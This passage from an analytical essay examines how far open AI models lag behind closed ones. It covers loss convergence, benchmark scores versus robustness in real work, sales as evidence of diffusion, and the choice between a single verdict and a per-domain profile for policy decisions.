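Convergence can take a long time, and the gap may grow before it shrinks. Gundlach and colleagues find that the gap in loss grows for 3.3 years, or for about ten years with an older estimate of how quickly loss falls with compute. The large developer can't keep multiplying its budget forever, since in year 15 it would be spending about $196 billion on a single model. Fogelson and colleagues show that the same measures still converge, but later, if compute grows more slowly, following a power law.

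The evidence so far is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the best score among models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had converged markedly, a result relevant to people who run models on a budget. To examine the gap for people who train models, they used model size as a rough stand-in for compute and found that the gap looked constant or was growing.

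Their theory also assumes that models learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. They say they are unsure whether it holds for models that learn by reinforcement or from data they generate themselves, as the leading models now do. This limitation is serious because models with almost the same pretraining loss can differ greatly in capability, as Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o1 showed. Models might therefore converge in loss without converging in capability.

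The choice of measure matters for policy. If the danger comes from reaching a fixed level of capability, such as being able to guide a novice through a harmful procedure, small developers will probably get there eventually, and export controls on chips can only delay them. The same controls may preserve an advantage while they are in force, which matters if the danger comes from being better than a rival.

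### Similar scores and real work

Interconnects argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more generally useful than open models with similar scores, because benchmarks miss some of their strengths. If so, the gap is larger than the scores suggest, and statements like the AI Index's claim that a gap has "effectively closed" are even less informative about how useful the models are for work.

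SemiAnalysis argues that open models already do much of the work people pay for. By August 2026, it considered GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* adds that AI researchers were still using the previous version, GLM-5.2, weeks after its release, partly because it was fast. These researchers can choose among many models, so they are unlikely to keep using a poor one out of curiosity.

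Both sides can be right about different kinds of work. Suppose an open and a closed model both succeed on 80% of familiar jobs, but on unfamiliar jobs the closed model succeeds 75% of the time and the open model 60%. The closed model's overall success rate is then 0.75 points higher at a firm where 5% of jobs are unfamiliar, and 7.5 points higher at a firm where half are. Interconnects therefore expects open models to spread in repetitive automation, and closed models to keep the market for assistants whose users constantly bring new problems.

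The evidence for greater robustness is suggestive at best. It consists mainly of experienced users' judgements, including SemiAnalysis's preference for Claude Fable over a Kimi model that scored higher. The forum study *How far behind are open models?* offers indirect support, since it found that open models lagged nearly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. But poor hosting of open models may have lengthened the private lags, and users who prefer Claude are partly judging the products built around it. A firm could get better evidence by randomly assigning incoming jobs to an open or a closed model and recording how much of the work its staff had to redo.

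Sales figures can't show whether a capability has diffused either. Pilz and colleagues note that a company can build its model into products that are inconvenient to leave, and keep its customers after its technical lead has gone. An open model might then be good enough for work that customers still give to that company's model. Interconnects argues that closed models also keep selling because the best ones keep making more valuable tasks possible, while open models make older tasks cheap. The first is the performance effect and the second is the access effect. An observer could therefore conclude from the older tasks that the capability had spread, and from spending that the leader was as far ahead as ever.

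### A profile or a single verdict

An evaluator can report one verdict, such as "open models are materially behind", or a profile with a separate result for each domain and kind of diffusion. With a threshold of 10 points, GLM-5.2 counts as materially behind because its average deficit is 15.2. A school that acted on this verdict would pay for a closed model to help with competition mathematics, where the deficit was only 1.5 points. A network defender might conclude that there was plenty of time, although GLM-5.2 was level in cyber skills with a closed model only four months older. A profile would let each look up the result relevant to their decision.

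Unlike a single verdict, a profile also shows what nobody has measured. The figures for cyber skills are mostly for downloadable models, and a hospital can learn little from them about what an attacker can run on a home computer.

But a profile is harder to produce than an overall score and easier to abuse. Each result rests on fewer tests, so it is noisier. A profile of four domains and four kinds of diffusion has 16 cells. If the cells are independent and each is tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 56%. Anyone who wanted to show that a gap was large, or had vanished, could probably find a cell that supports the claim.

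Filling the cells also takes judgement. The survey by Lbath and colleagues is a profile covering four tasks and four levels of access. AI agents produced a first version, and two authors then scored the 16 most recent cells themselves. They agreed with the agents on the level of autonomy in only 10 cells. After they wrote down their scoring rules and the agents rescored everything, they agreed on 15.

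A single verdict is more useful than separate results when a consequence has to follow automatically. A regulator can write "more than 10 points on this index" into a rule, and two forecasters can bet on it, but 16 conflicting results are hard to use for either purpose. However, someone has to decide how much weight to give mathematics relative to hacking, and people who read only the verdict won't see that decision.

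For most decisions, it is probably best to use a profile and have the decision-maker name in advance the one cell the decision will be based on. An official reviewing export controls could choose models that Chinese companies trained themselves, tested on long software tasks. A network defender could choose downloadable models tested on cyber tasks, with the lag measured in months. Each gets a clear verdict and can still see from the other cells if, for instance, open models catch up in a neighbouring field first.
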